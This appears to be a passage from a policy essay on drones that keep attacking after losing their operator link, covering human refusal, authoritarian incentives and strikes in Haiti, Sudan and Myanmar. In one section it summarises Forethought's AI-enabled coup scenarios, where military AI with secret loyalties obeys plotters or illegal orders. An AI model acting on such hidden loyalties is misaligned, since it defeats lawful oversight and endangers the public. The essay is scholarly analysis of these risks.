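In one experiment he cites, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the researchers made the officers anxious, their errors almost doubled, and they shot about one in five surrendering suspects. Another team put US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat and found that it impaired their thinking more than being drunk would have. A third study found that angry American soldiers were more likely to hit and kick non-combatants.

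Operators away from the fighting can also judge badly. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and neither expertise nor warnings reliably prevent this. They sometimes trust them too little, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded data showing that an Iranian airliner was climbing and shot it down. People also make more mistakes when they have to switch suddenly from watching a screen to making a difficult decision, as an operator under an abort rule often would.

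Heller concludes that people decide better in the "cooler moments" before a battle, when they program and activate a weapon. He favours what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under this approach, people would choose a lawful type of target and check beforehand that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could, instead of trying to control each attack as it happened.

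He also doubts that compassion prevents many deaths. He cites an estimate that mistaken identity caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and compassion cannot stop someone from killing a civilian they believe to be a fighter. He thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that soldiers should keep the freedom not to pull the trigger, even when the target is lawful. Heller answers that an enemy who is spared may go on to kill someone else. He gives an example from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the man could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were.

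Heller is right that an operator who can still steer the weapon late in an attack can make the strike worse, even turning a lawful attack into a crime. Russian pilots have deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson, whereas software that tracks a marked truck will not leave it to chase a passing cyclist, as an angry operator might.

Heller's evidence is less of a problem for an operator who can stop an attack but cannot order a new one. If the pilot is too tired or frightened to notice the family, the drone hits the truck, as it would have done with fallback autonomy. A veto can still do harm if the operator spares a truck full of rockets, or if the crew launches more carelessly because it expects the operator to catch mistakes. But most of Heller's evidence concerns people who shoot when they should not, so it is a better reason to limit what an operator can do late in an attack than to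 remove the veto.

However calmly they deliberate, the people who program the drone also cannot know that a family will get into the truck an hour later. Certification in advance is therefore much better suited to a torpedo that hunts submarines than to a drone that hunts pickup trucks.

To support his claim about obedience, Heller cites the large number of civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill. This shows that many soldiers obey such orders, but not how many refuse, because refused orders cause no deaths that could be counted. The limited evidence about drone crews also suggests that they usually obey. If operators refuse 2 percent of strikes after launch instead of 20 percent, then for every 1,000 orders, drones that continue after losing their link would carry out only about six strikes that a person would have stopped, compared with 57 in the earlier example.

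Heller quotes some roboticists who believe engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it identifies as civilian, and prevent commanders from overriding this rule. Such a weapon could turn away from the truck if it identified the family as civilians. That would guard against error and perhaps against some illegal orders. But a government that controls the software may be able to change the rule, or have its engineers define the people it wants to kill as legitimate targets.

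### The claim that survives

Once a weapon with fallback autonomy loses its link, nobody can respond to later changes, so it will carry out some strikes that an operator would have stopped. People can still refuse before launch, and those who object to the order itself may need no later chance. The claim that fallback autonomy removes the last human refusal is therefore too broad.

Losing the chance to refuse matters little when a drone is already locked onto a truck 500 metres away. It matters more when the drone has a long way to fly or chooses its own target, and most when operators would often have called off the strike. That last condition is the least certain, because nobody knows how often operators with a working link refuse.

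## Whether a ruler who wants obedient force would choose fallback autonomy

Fallback autonomy is one of the weaker ways for a ruler who fears refusal to make force more obedient. It removes only the decisions that would come after a weapon loses its link, and it removes them for the ruler as well as the operator. It works better against jamming than against disobedience, although a ruler who inherits weapons built to withstand jamming may also use them for other purposes.

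### Buying loyalty

Most rulers pay for obedience, and selectorate theory tries to explain whom they pay, and how much, from the number of people whose support they need. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, which means the voters in a democracy and perhaps senior officers and party members in a dictatorship. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in power. Leaders can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law, or on private rewards for the coalition, such as monopolies and bribes.

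In their example, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If the coalition has ten members, the leader can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer that. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10 and would rather have the public good.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between 60 drone operators and four launchers. If the 60 operators made up the whole coalition, they would each get less than $17 and would be better off with the public good. The four launchers would each get $250. On this theory, a ruler who needs fewer armed people can treat everyone else worse.

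Loyalty also depends on how easily the ruler could replace a supporter. Someone who helps a challenger to power cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. In the model, the chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the pool from which supporters are chosen. If a ruler needs ten supporters and can choose them from 20 people, a defector has a 50 percent chance. If the ruler can choose from 1,000 people, the chance is 1 percent, so supporters will stay loyal for smaller rewards.

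Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found this reasoning appealing but argued that the statistical technique used in the theory's main tests biased the results. The theory's logic is therefore more useful here than its statistical findings.

### The general who could take over

Soldiers differ from other supporters because they can overthrow the ruler by force. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one.

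In their model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him forces, and the general decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever then commands the army, including a general who has seized power, has to defeat a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

Let F be the strength of the general's forces, measured against the ruler's own guards, and T the strength of the threat on the same scale. Let b be the general's share of the benefits of ruling if he stays loyal, where 1 means all of them, and c what it costs him to attempt a coup. A coup succeeds with probability F/(F + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability F/(F + T). The general stays loyal if:

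T ≥ (F/c) × [F/(F + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose the general's forces are four times as strong as the ruler's guards, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The general stays loyal only if the threat, T, is at least 8. When T is 1, loyalty is worth 0.4 to him and a coup is worth 0.54, so he attempts the coup. When T is 12, he would probably lose power soon after winning it, so a coup is worth only 0.1 and he stays loyal, which is worth 0.125.

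The ruler can pay the general more. If b rises to 0.7, the general stays loyal whatever the threat. The ruler could also cut the general's forces until they only match the guards. That makes the general loyal too, but the army would then defeat a threat of 12 only one time in 13, instead of one in four.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always keep the general loyal, though sometimes only by weakening the army. In their model, coups happen when the general knows that the threat is small and the ruler does not. As support, they cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis.

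A general can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save a ruler from a popular uprising. They reliably defend the ruler only when the uprising is radical enough to threaten everyone at the top. A ruler might hope that more obedient weapons would keep fighting when the army would rather stand aside.

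### Replacing the people who enforce

In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff used selectorate theory to argue that autonomous weapons would appeal to authoritarian rulers mainly for use at home. Rulers have always relied on people to intimidate the population, and those people want money and status in return. Replacing them with weapons would remove the need to reward them and the risk that they change their minds about a policy. Roff argued that if weapons could use surveillance data to find their own targets, a ruler could intimidate even members of the winning coalition instead of paying them.

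Roff considered the objection that rulers also need large bureaucracies, whose members expect rewards. She accepted this but replied that nobody has yet seen a system of repression that did not depend on human enforcers. That is true, but it leaves open how few people such a system would need. Someone would still have to program and repair the weapons and supply the surveillance data, so automation might shift a ruler's dependence from soldiers to technicians without ending it.

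Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report written in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, goes further and describes AI systems that fully replace soldiers and officials and are loyal to a single leader. In one of its scenarios, a government buys military robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. The report assumed AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written.

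Davidson said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution is a strong barrier to a president who wants to seize power, and that current law might allow robots to obey the president instead. He thinks a plot could succeed if a tenth of the robots secretly obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Roff and Forethought both describe replacing people all the way from the order to the strike. Fallback autonomy takes away only one late decision.

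### What else a ruler could choose

Rulers usually first choose carefully whom to arm. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority for Iraq's security services, as McMahon and Slantchev note. Many rulers also keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, and coups against those who do are less likely to succeed, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. But officers shut out of power may rebel. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* cites research finding that army splinter groups are especially likely to revolt against rulers who concentrate power in themselves. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that leaders who came to power through rebellion can often share power with their commanders instead, because years of fighting together have made their promises credible.

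Foreign fighters have few ties to the people they may have to attack, which was one reason Bahrain's forces obeyed in 2011. But Machiavelli warned that a capable mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness and an incapable one will ruin his employer. Hiring foreigners is easiest for rulers with oil revenue or foreign aid. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) found that governments with such income respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods such as freedom of assembly, while governments without it provide more of them.

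A commenter on Roff's post suggested an option that needs much less advanced technology than full autonomy. A ruler could gather remote operators in a small number of buildings and record everything they do, so that "a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed remote operators". The operators could still refuse, but a supervisor would see it at once and could replace them.

The table compares these options with full autonomy and fallback autonomy from the ruler's point of view. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these things.

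| Option | Refusal | Recall | Cost | Error | Visibility | Exposure to a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected loyal units | Unlikely while their privileges last | Yes, by order | High and continuing | Ordinary human error | High | They guard against the army but could turn on the ruler |
| Foreign fighters | Unlikely while the money lasts | Yes, while the money lasts | High | Higher if they do not know the country | High | Their commander may seize power or change sides |
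| A few loyalists supervising many remote operators | Possible, but easy to notice and override | Yes, while the link works | Moderate | Human error and a limited view of the scene | Moderate | High if the supervisors turn or plotters take the building |
| Full autonomy | Only by those who order, program or maintain the weapons | Only if the weapons keep a working link | High to develop, lower to run | Hard to predict, and one fault may affect every weapon | High once in use | Depends on who controls the software |
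| Fallback autonomy | Unchanged before launch, impossible once the link is lost for good | None once the link is lost for good | Low if the drone already has a camera and computer | Rises with the length of the flight | Low, because it can be a software setting | Slightly higher, because mutineers' weapons continue too |

Fallback autonomy is cheap and easy to hide, but it does less than the other options to prevent refusal. A ruler can combine it with any option that uses drones, so the realistic choice is often whether to add it to a loyal unit's weapons.

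### How much obedience fallback would buy

Once a drone has lost its link, no operator can refuse, so the ruler only has to decide whether a strike without further orders is better than no strike. If the ruler values a wanted strike at 1 and an unwanted one at −4, programming the drone to continue its attack is better only if the ruler would want to call off fewer than one strike in five. How often operators refuse doesn't affect this calculation.

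Refusal also matters in less direct ways. If the drone returns, the crew might refuse to fly it again. They might also have made it return by switching off their transmitter, then blamed jamming. A ruler who suspected crews of faking jamming would have reason to choose fallback autonomy as a guard against refusal.

If links rarely fail, though, the ruler gains very little from fallback autonomy. Suppose operators refuse at the earlier illustrative rates, 5 percent before launch and 20 percent after it, but the link fails on only 2 percent of flights. Of 1,000 orders, 950 lead to a launch, and 19 of those drones lose their link. If those 19 continue, the ruler gets about four strikes that operators would have refused. Operators still refuse about 186 strikes on the 931 flights that keep their link.

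Cutting the link deliberately would prevent more refusals, but pilots could still decline to mark a target. If the software also chose the targets, the weapons would be close to fully autonomous, and the ruler would no longer need most of the pilots.

### What the ruler gives up

A ruler, like a pilot, may want to call off a strike while the drone is in the air, because talks have succeeded or because the convoy it is approaching turns out to carry an ally. If the drone has lost its link, neither of them can stop it.

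A drone with fallback autonomy also carries out the last instructions it received, whoever gave them. Suppose a disloyal colonel launches ten drones at the presidential palace, and the ruler's allies run the network that carries the link. The allies can save the palace by switching off the network if the drones return when they lose the link, but not if they continue. This protection is only partial, because the colonel might get round it by using his own radios or changing the program. Still, a ruler who fears a coup more than a refusal has good reason to want drones that stop when they lose the link.

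Fallback autonomy could instead help the ruler if plotters seized the ruler's own control room. Drones set to continue after losing their link would finish their attacks on the plotters rather than turn back. But this helps only with drones already in the air, and small ones cannot stay up for long.

The people who set the lost-link program gain power as well. Forethought warns that developers could build secret loyalties into military AI, or that someone could hack into weapons a state already has. Software that tracks a truck is much simpler than the systems Forethought describes, and should be easier to inspect. But a reluctant technician could just change the setting on a few hundred drones from "continue" to "crash", and perhaps nobody would notice until the drones lost their links in a crisis.

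Thieves and rebels could use the weapons too. Target-search drones would be especially useful to them because the drones would not need trained pilots or a link that the government could jam.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union had a strong reason to let weapons strike without contact with commanders, but it still kept people involved. Its leaders feared that an American nuclear attack could kill them within minutes, before they could order retaliation, so the country built Perimeter, a system for launching its missiles after such an attack.

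*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes from a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said that he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger known as the Dead Hand. If sensors detected the shaking, light and radiation of a nuclear attack, and the leaders were dead or could not communicate, the system would launch special command missiles. Surikov's director and the Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of another general, and the Soviet Union never built it.

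The system the Soviet Union did build entered service in 1985 with three duty officers in an underground bunker, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The officers were to launch command missiles if someone had activated the system, the leadership was dead, and a nuclear strike had taken place, according to The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge*. The command missiles would then transmit launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which would take off even if their own crews were dead.

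Perimeter therefore made the missile crews unnecessary but left three officers who could refuse. It is closer to a system in which a few loyalists control many weapons than to a drone with fallback autonomy. The United States also relied on officers, through predelegation, which Blair (1993), the former Minuteman launch officer, called the country's "own version of the doomsday machine".

The notes of Surikov's interview do not include Akhromeev's reason for rejecting the automatic design. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the website of David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter, mentions only "second thoughts". The most likely reason, found in spoken remarks that a Daily Kos user reposted (2009), is that even Soviet planners thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. A false alarm could have destroyed the country. A ruler may hardly care if a small drone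 hits the wrong truck, so Soviet caution about Perimeter is weak evidence of how a ruler would treat drones.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, thought it was "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it (West Hawaii Today (2012)). Likewise, a ruler who wanted fallback autonomy to frighten opponents would have to tell them about it, which would make it harder to claim that it was only meant to defeat jamming.

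### Party control of the Chinese army

China's army answers to the Communist Party. The army has published no official policy on the ethics of military AI, so Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, examined articles in its newspapers and journals. Metcalf concluded that the army's main difficulty is how to benefit from autonomous weapons while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. When an operator activates an autonomous weapon, the software takes over at some point, and Metcalf wrote that Chinese military doctrine did not accept this.

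In 2021 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, printed two opposing views of uncrewed warfare. One writer expected that uncrewed weapons would eventually do nearly all the fighting. The other replied that humans must keep the "right to fire", and pointed to civilians killed by American drones. The second writer relied on the law of war and did not mention the Party. Metcalf acknowledges that none of the articles on military AI discussed the Party's role, so the link to Party control is an inference from the army's wider writing on ethics.

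The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't suggest that operators would be able to refuse. The Party may want humans to hold the right to fire because it appoints and supervises the officers who hold it. General Xu went to prison for refusing the order to lead troops into Beijing. A centralised system might therefore require human approval for every strike, punish operators who withhold it, and still program its weapons to return if they lose contact with headquarters.

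China's position may also be changing. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarised another PLA Daily article, which described a human in the loop as an intermediate stage before armies move to a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Defense One (2025) described a Chinese brigade that combines armoured vehicles, drone swarms and loitering munitions. The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reported that officials still say publicly that all military AI should remain under human control, but that position does not specify what a weapon should do when it loses its link.

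### Weapons that outlast the reason for buying them

A ruler may end up with fallback autonomy without choosing it. A democratic government at war might buy drones with this feature only because the enemy jams its radios, and a later leader might then turn the state authoritarian. Davidson cites Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader would inherit the weapons, the software and the trained crews without having to make a purchase that could raise suspicion.

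The guardianship model shows why the danger could grow even if the same ruler stays in power. In the earlier example, the general is loyal while the country faces a threat of 12 but attempts a coup when the threat falls to 1. A wartime ruler has good reason to worry about jamming and less to worry about disloyalty. The armed forces will still have the weapons after the war, when disloyalty may be the greater worry.

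Inheriting these weapons would help a ruler only to a point. Small attack drones are cheap, armies use them up quickly, and their batteries and electronics age in storage, though the software and factories are likely to outlast the drones themselves. Someone would also have to adapt the targeting for use at home, which would give engineers and officers another chance to refuse.

### When each choice makes sense

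Selected loyal units suit a ruler who can draw on a privileged group and keep it privileged. Foreign fighters make sense for a rich ruler with few supporters at home, especially in a short crisis. A few loyalists supervising remote operators may be best for a ruler with secure communications and little fear of jamming, because the ruler can still recall weapons and replace an operator who refuses. Full autonomy is rational only for a ruler who trusts the people who control the software more than the soldiers it would replace, and who can accept its mistakes.

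Fallback autonomy is worth adding if links often fail, the ruler would rarely want to recall a strike, and the weapons are unlikely to fall into disloyal hands. The case is stronger if the ruler suspects crews of faking lost links. A ruler who mainly fears a coup should usually prefer weapons that return when they lose their link.

There seems to be no study of whether authoritarian governments adopt fallback autonomy more readily than democracies. The best-documented users are Ukraine, which has an elected government, and Russia, which has an authoritarian one. They are fighting each other under heavy jamming, and both have bought many fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. Jamming explains their choices well enough, and two countries in one war cannot show what effect the type of regime has.

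Counting the countries that own "autonomous weapons" would not settle the question either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack from software that guides a weapon over the last stretch after it loses contact with its operator. A useful comparison would have to make the same distinction, and record what each government's weapons do when the link fails and how much jamming that government expects. But manufacturers and armies rarely publish the lost-link settings.

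## Whether this matters for violence against a country's own population

A government could use weapons with fallback autonomy against its own people, but so far governments seem to have had little need for that autonomy. Their links usually work at home, so operators can stay in control. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe people steering explosive drones in Haiti, dropping mortar shells by hand in Myanmar and shooting protesters with rifles in Iran. None describes a drone with fallback autonomy attacking protesters.

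### Crowds, named opponents and rebels

How much fallback autonomy would matter depends on whom the government is attacking. The table gives rough judgements for three settings.

| Setting | Would links fail? | Would operators refuse? | Could current machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersing a crowd in a city | Rarely | Quite possibly, if the crowd is unarmed | They could attack a crowded place, but not police a protest |
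| Killing a named opponent | Rarely outdoors, more often inside buildings | Sometimes, but a small crew is easy to replace | Yes if a person picks out the target, unreliably if software has to |
| Fighting rebels in territory the state does not control | Often | Rarely, if the targets are armed | Yes against vehicles, with a high risk of hitting civilians |

A ruler has most reason to fear refusal when the target is a crowd. The security forces in Leipzig held back when they faced a crowd of their compatriots, and soldiers in Madagascar urged others not to shoot at a crowd. But police in a city can put antennas on nearby roofs, so they should rarely lose the link to a drone. A drone without a link could fly to the coordinates of a square and explode there without having to recognise anything. Distinguishing someone throwing petrol bombs from the people standing nearby is much harder for software.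 A ruler who wants the crowd to go home also has little use for a weapon that cannot detect when people have started to leave.

Killing a named opponent takes only a few people, whom a ruler can choose carefully. Rynearson refused to join an operation of this kind, and it went ahead without him. The link could fail if the target goes indoors, because walls weaken radio signals. Software can follow a person whom a pilot has marked, but finding that person without a pilot's help is harder. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out, for example, that phone data gives only a rough location and cannot establish who is carrying the phone.

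Rebels are the most like an enemy army. They may have jammers, and hills or distance may cut off signals from the nearest government base. Pilots have less reason to spare people who are shooting at the pilots' own side. But rebels often drive ordinary pickup trucks and live among civilians, so software that searched for them would probably hit many people who were not fighting.

Links therefore tend to fail where operators are least likely to refuse. Suppose, using invented rates, that operators would refuse 40 percent of strikes on crowds, but only 1 percent of the drones sent on those strikes lose their link. If the drones continue after losing it, 1,000 launches would include about four strikes that an operator would have stopped. If operators would refuse only 2 percent of strikes on rebels, but 40 percent of the drones lose their link, 1,000 launches would include about eight such strikes.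 Fallback autonomy might therefore override few refusals in either setting.

### Control of the airwaves

The main reason to doubt that fallback autonomy matters at home is that a government usually controls the airwaves there. It decides who may use which radio frequencies and can reserve some for its own drones. Its police can find and arrest someone running a jammer.

Police can also use much stronger transmitters than a drone crew at the front. Suppose a protester switches on a jammer 100 metres from a police drone that takes its commands from a relay 200 metres away. If both transmit with equal power, the noise reaches the drone four times stronger than the command. If the relay has 40 times the jammer's power, the command arrives ten times stronger than the noise. In Ukraine, such a powerful signal could help the enemy find and kill the crew, but transmitting from the roof of a police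 station is much less dangerous.

Jamming is therefore a weak justification for fallback autonomy in a city the government controls, since remote control works there. The justification is stronger if the ruler fears a mutiny, because rebel soldiers might have military jammers.

For the same reason, choosing fallback autonomy where nobody could jam the drones would reveal more about a government's motives. Suppose one in ten governments buying armed drones worries that operators will refuse. Under heavy jamming, 90 percent of the worried governments and 80 percent of the others choose drones that continue without a link. This choice raises the chance that a government is worried only from 10 to 11 percent. Suppose that without jamming, half of the worried governments still choose such drones, but only 5 percent of the others do. The same choice then raises the chance to about 53 percent.

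Even without jamming, there may be an innocent explanation for drones set to strike after losing their link. They might have come from the factory with that setting, or the government might have bought them for a remote border. The setting would also have little effect in a city with reliable links unless someone cut them on purpose. Buying such drones would be more suspicious if the government also gave commanders a way to cut a pilot's link during a strike.

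### What an internet shutdown does to a drone's link

Governments themselves sometimes disrupt communications during protests. Iran cut off the internet on January 8, 2026, after weeks of nationwide protests. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) called it the closest the country had come to a total shutdown. The government was also reportedly using military-grade jammers against the satellite signals that some Iranians had relied on to get online through Starlink.

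Interference with GPS, which Starlink terminals use, increased around large cities after the shutdown began, according to The Washington Times (2026). One terminal lost a steady 20 percent of its data and never got a stable connection in 24 minutes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026). News reports often repeated a figure of 80 percent, but Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traced it to an activist who had been describing only the worst-affected areas.

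None of this shows that any armed drone lost its link. Whether a drone would lose its link depends on how it communicates. Most small attack drones exchange radio signals directly with their controller, so shutting down the internet does not affect them. A drone controlled through the mobile phone network would lose its link if the government switched that network off, unless officials kept part of it running for themselves. Jamming Starlink could also cut off a drone that used it.

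False GPS signals would leave a direct radio link intact, but could make a drone miscalculate its position. If the drone had also lost its link, it might miss its base when returning, or hit the wrong building when flying to programmed coordinates.

A government could therefore cut off its own drones while trying to silence protesters, and could later cite that interference as a reason to let drones continue after losing their link. The argument would be weak, because officials know what they plan to jam and could choose drones that use another kind of link. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* described an Iranian police video in which camera drones hovered outside apartment windows to find people chanting against the government. It is unclear how those drones communicated, or whether the police made the video during the shutdown.

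### Haiti's explosive drones

Haiti's government has used armed drones extensively in the capital, Port-au-Prince. Since March 2025, a task force created by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has attacked criminal gangs with small explosive drones. Pilots see the drone's view through goggles and steer it until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), a report from the city. The task force includes Haitian police and almost 200 foreigners from Vectus Global, a private military company run by Erik Prince, founder of the security firm Blackwater.

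Drone strikes in Haiti killed 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 21, 2026, according to a Human Rights Watch count in Reuters' *60 civilians among hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes* (2026). The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children. More than half of the children died in an attack on a sports centre where a gang was handing out gifts. The number of attacks rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

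The number of civilians killed is disputed. Il Post reported that relatives of the dead and gang members put it in the hundreds. In its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), BINUH, the United Nations office in the country, counted 32 residents with no gang ties among the people killed or injured by drones and helicopters in the last three months of 2025. Subtracting its figures for ground operations from its totals suggests that residents with no gang ties were about 5 percent of the people killed or injured from the air, compared with 19 percent in ground operations. That comparison depends on who was counted as a gang member, and BINUH knew of no official investigation into any of the deaths.

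The pilots had live video, so they could in principle have refused late in an attack, but there is no public record of how often they did. The government relied on people, many of them foreigners with few ties to the residents. It may have hired them for their skill, and their obedience may have been a further advantage.

The strikes have continued. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reported that explosive drones killed or injured nine residents with no gang ties, six of them children, between April and June 2026. Salvadoran troops arrived in late October with their own explosive drones, and three of the soldiers died in an accident while handling one. The gangs are also a serious danger, and in July and August they killed 164 civilians around Kenscoff, south of the capital. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for years told Il Post that drones had helped police take a strategic mountain checkpoint there.

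### Myanmar, Sudan and Iran

Myanmar's military is fighting a civil war. The UN verified that it killed at least 702 civilians from August 2025 to the end of January 2026, according to Dawn's *Myanmar army killed over 700 civilians in six months*. At least 505 of them died in attacks by jets, drones, gyrocopters and paramotors, which are powered paragliders. Fortify Rights (2026), a human rights group, collected data on 304 paramotor and gyrocopter attacks on civilians since December 2024. The Week's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians* (2026) reports that the people flying these aircraft drop mortar shells by hand, and that some paramotor pilots cut their engines to glide silently towards the target.

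In October 2025, one of these paramotor attacks killed at least 24 people at a candlelight vigil against the planned election, according to Ground News. This is the closest of these cases to a drone attack on a protest, but the paramotor had a pilot on board. The military also relies on pilots in much faster aircraft. Airstrikes killed about 60 people in three days in November 2026, around 20 of them at a wedding venue, according to AFP's *Three Myanmar airstrikes in 3 days leave scores dead* (2026). It is less clear how the military controls its drones in the last moments of an attack.

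In Sudan, the army and a rival paramilitary force have both attacked civilians with drones. The UN human rights office's statement *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict* reports that drones killed at least 880 civilians between January and April 2026, more than 80 percent of all civilian deaths in the conflict. The toll passed 1,000 within five months, according to ABC News' *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months*. A March 4 strike on a market and hospital in Al-Muglad killed at least 50 people. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* lists it among attacks in a region where the UN attributed at least 152 civilian deaths to army drones.

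These reports do not establish whether operators controlled the drones until impact. A hospital doesn't move, so a drone could hit one without a link by flying to programmed coordinates. If drones in Sudan were attacking without an operator, this could therefore easily go unnoticed.

When Iran suppressed protests in January 2026, people with guns did the killing. Amnesty International verified videos of security forces firing rifles and shotguns at protesters from streets and rooftops. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026) reported that security forces also used mounted machine guns. Iran International's *Heavy force used against protesters in western Iran* (2026) cited a witness in the city of Borujerd who said the authorities used drones and water cannon to disperse a crowd, but attributed the gunfire to security forces.

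In each country, commanders found enough people willing to attack. This suggests that fear of refusal did not force them to rely on autonomous weapons, though some soldiers or pilots may have quietly held back. People on the ground usually cannot tell whether a drone is still linked to its operator, so witnesses might not recognise a strike made after the link was lost.

### The rules on lethal force by police

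The law restricts killing by police more tightly than killing in war. International human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing at all times, and UN standards from 1979 and 1990 help to define what that means for police. Lethal force has to pass three tests:

- **Necessity.** Police may use firearms only against a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
- **Proportionality.** The force must match the seriousness of the threat and the purpose of using it.
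- **Last resort.** Milder methods must have failed or have no prospect of working.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that autonomous weapons would struggle to judge whether force is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Software might misread a person's voice or face, and could not judge how much force a threat justified. It could not calm someone down or negotiate as a police officer can. People might behave strangely when facing a machine, and the software could mistake this for aggression. Protests would be especially difficult because peaceful and violent people mix, and some carry gas masks or mock weapons to make a point.

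Much of this argument relies on predictions about what software won't be able to do. AI is improving quickly, and future systems might recognise a mock weapon or persuade someone to surrender. Human Rights Watch also objects that a machine that kills people on the basis of data violates their dignity, an objection that would apply however good the software became.

A more basic problem is that a drone that simply holds its lock on a person cannot respond if he surrenders. Suppose a gunman threatens hostages and a police pilot lawfully marks him as a target. The drone loses its link 500 metres away, 18 seconds before impact at the speed assumed earlier. During those seconds the gunman drops his gun and raises his hands. Killing him is no longer necessary, and milder methods would now work, but the drone hits him anyway. A police bullet cannot be recalled either, but it covers 20 metres in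 less than a tenth of a second.

The drone's blast might also become disproportionate if a hostage ran towards the gunman. If the drone turned back while he still held his gun, the hostages might die. But police at the scene may have marksmen, negotiators and a reliable link, which makes it hard to justify a weapon that nobody can call off.

UN experts have been more explicit about protests. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". In 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, wrote that officers should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their standard would also exclude target-lock fallback, which many definitions of autonomous weapons do not cover.

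The laws of war are more permissive, because they allow attacks on enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at the time. This gives a government a reason to describe its opponents as fighters. Gulf News reported that Iran presented protests in the country as foreign-backed warfare. However, the laws of war apply only when there is actually an armed conflict, regardless of how a government describes the situation.

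A working link does not make a strike lawful either. Pilots controlled the drones in Haiti, but the UN human rights chief said in October 2025 that the strikes were disproportionate and probably unlawful, Reuters reported.

Human Rights Watch also warns that the mere existence of autonomous weapons could keep people from protesting. Roff similarly argues that rulers would use them to intimidate their populations. But a crowd that cannot tell whether an armed drone has an operator may fear one with an operator just as much.

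### How military weapons reach police and border forces

Police can acquire fallback autonomy without asking for it if they buy or borrow drones that a manufacturer has programmed for war. The American directive on autonomous weapons would not require anyone to review that programming, because it does not cover police or border forces.

Armies sometimes do police work themselves, such as guarding borders or suppressing unrest, and can then use their weapons of war for policing without transferring them to another force. Wyatt, a defence researcher in Australia, examined how uncrewed and autonomous weapons could affect law enforcement, border security and internal repression in Southeast Asia, where the line between military and police force is often blurred.

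In Haiti, the contractor Vectus helped bring explosive drones into police operations. The US State Department licensed the company to export its services there, according to Reuters. In August 2025, an explosive drone accidentally went off at a police SWAT base and killed two officers.

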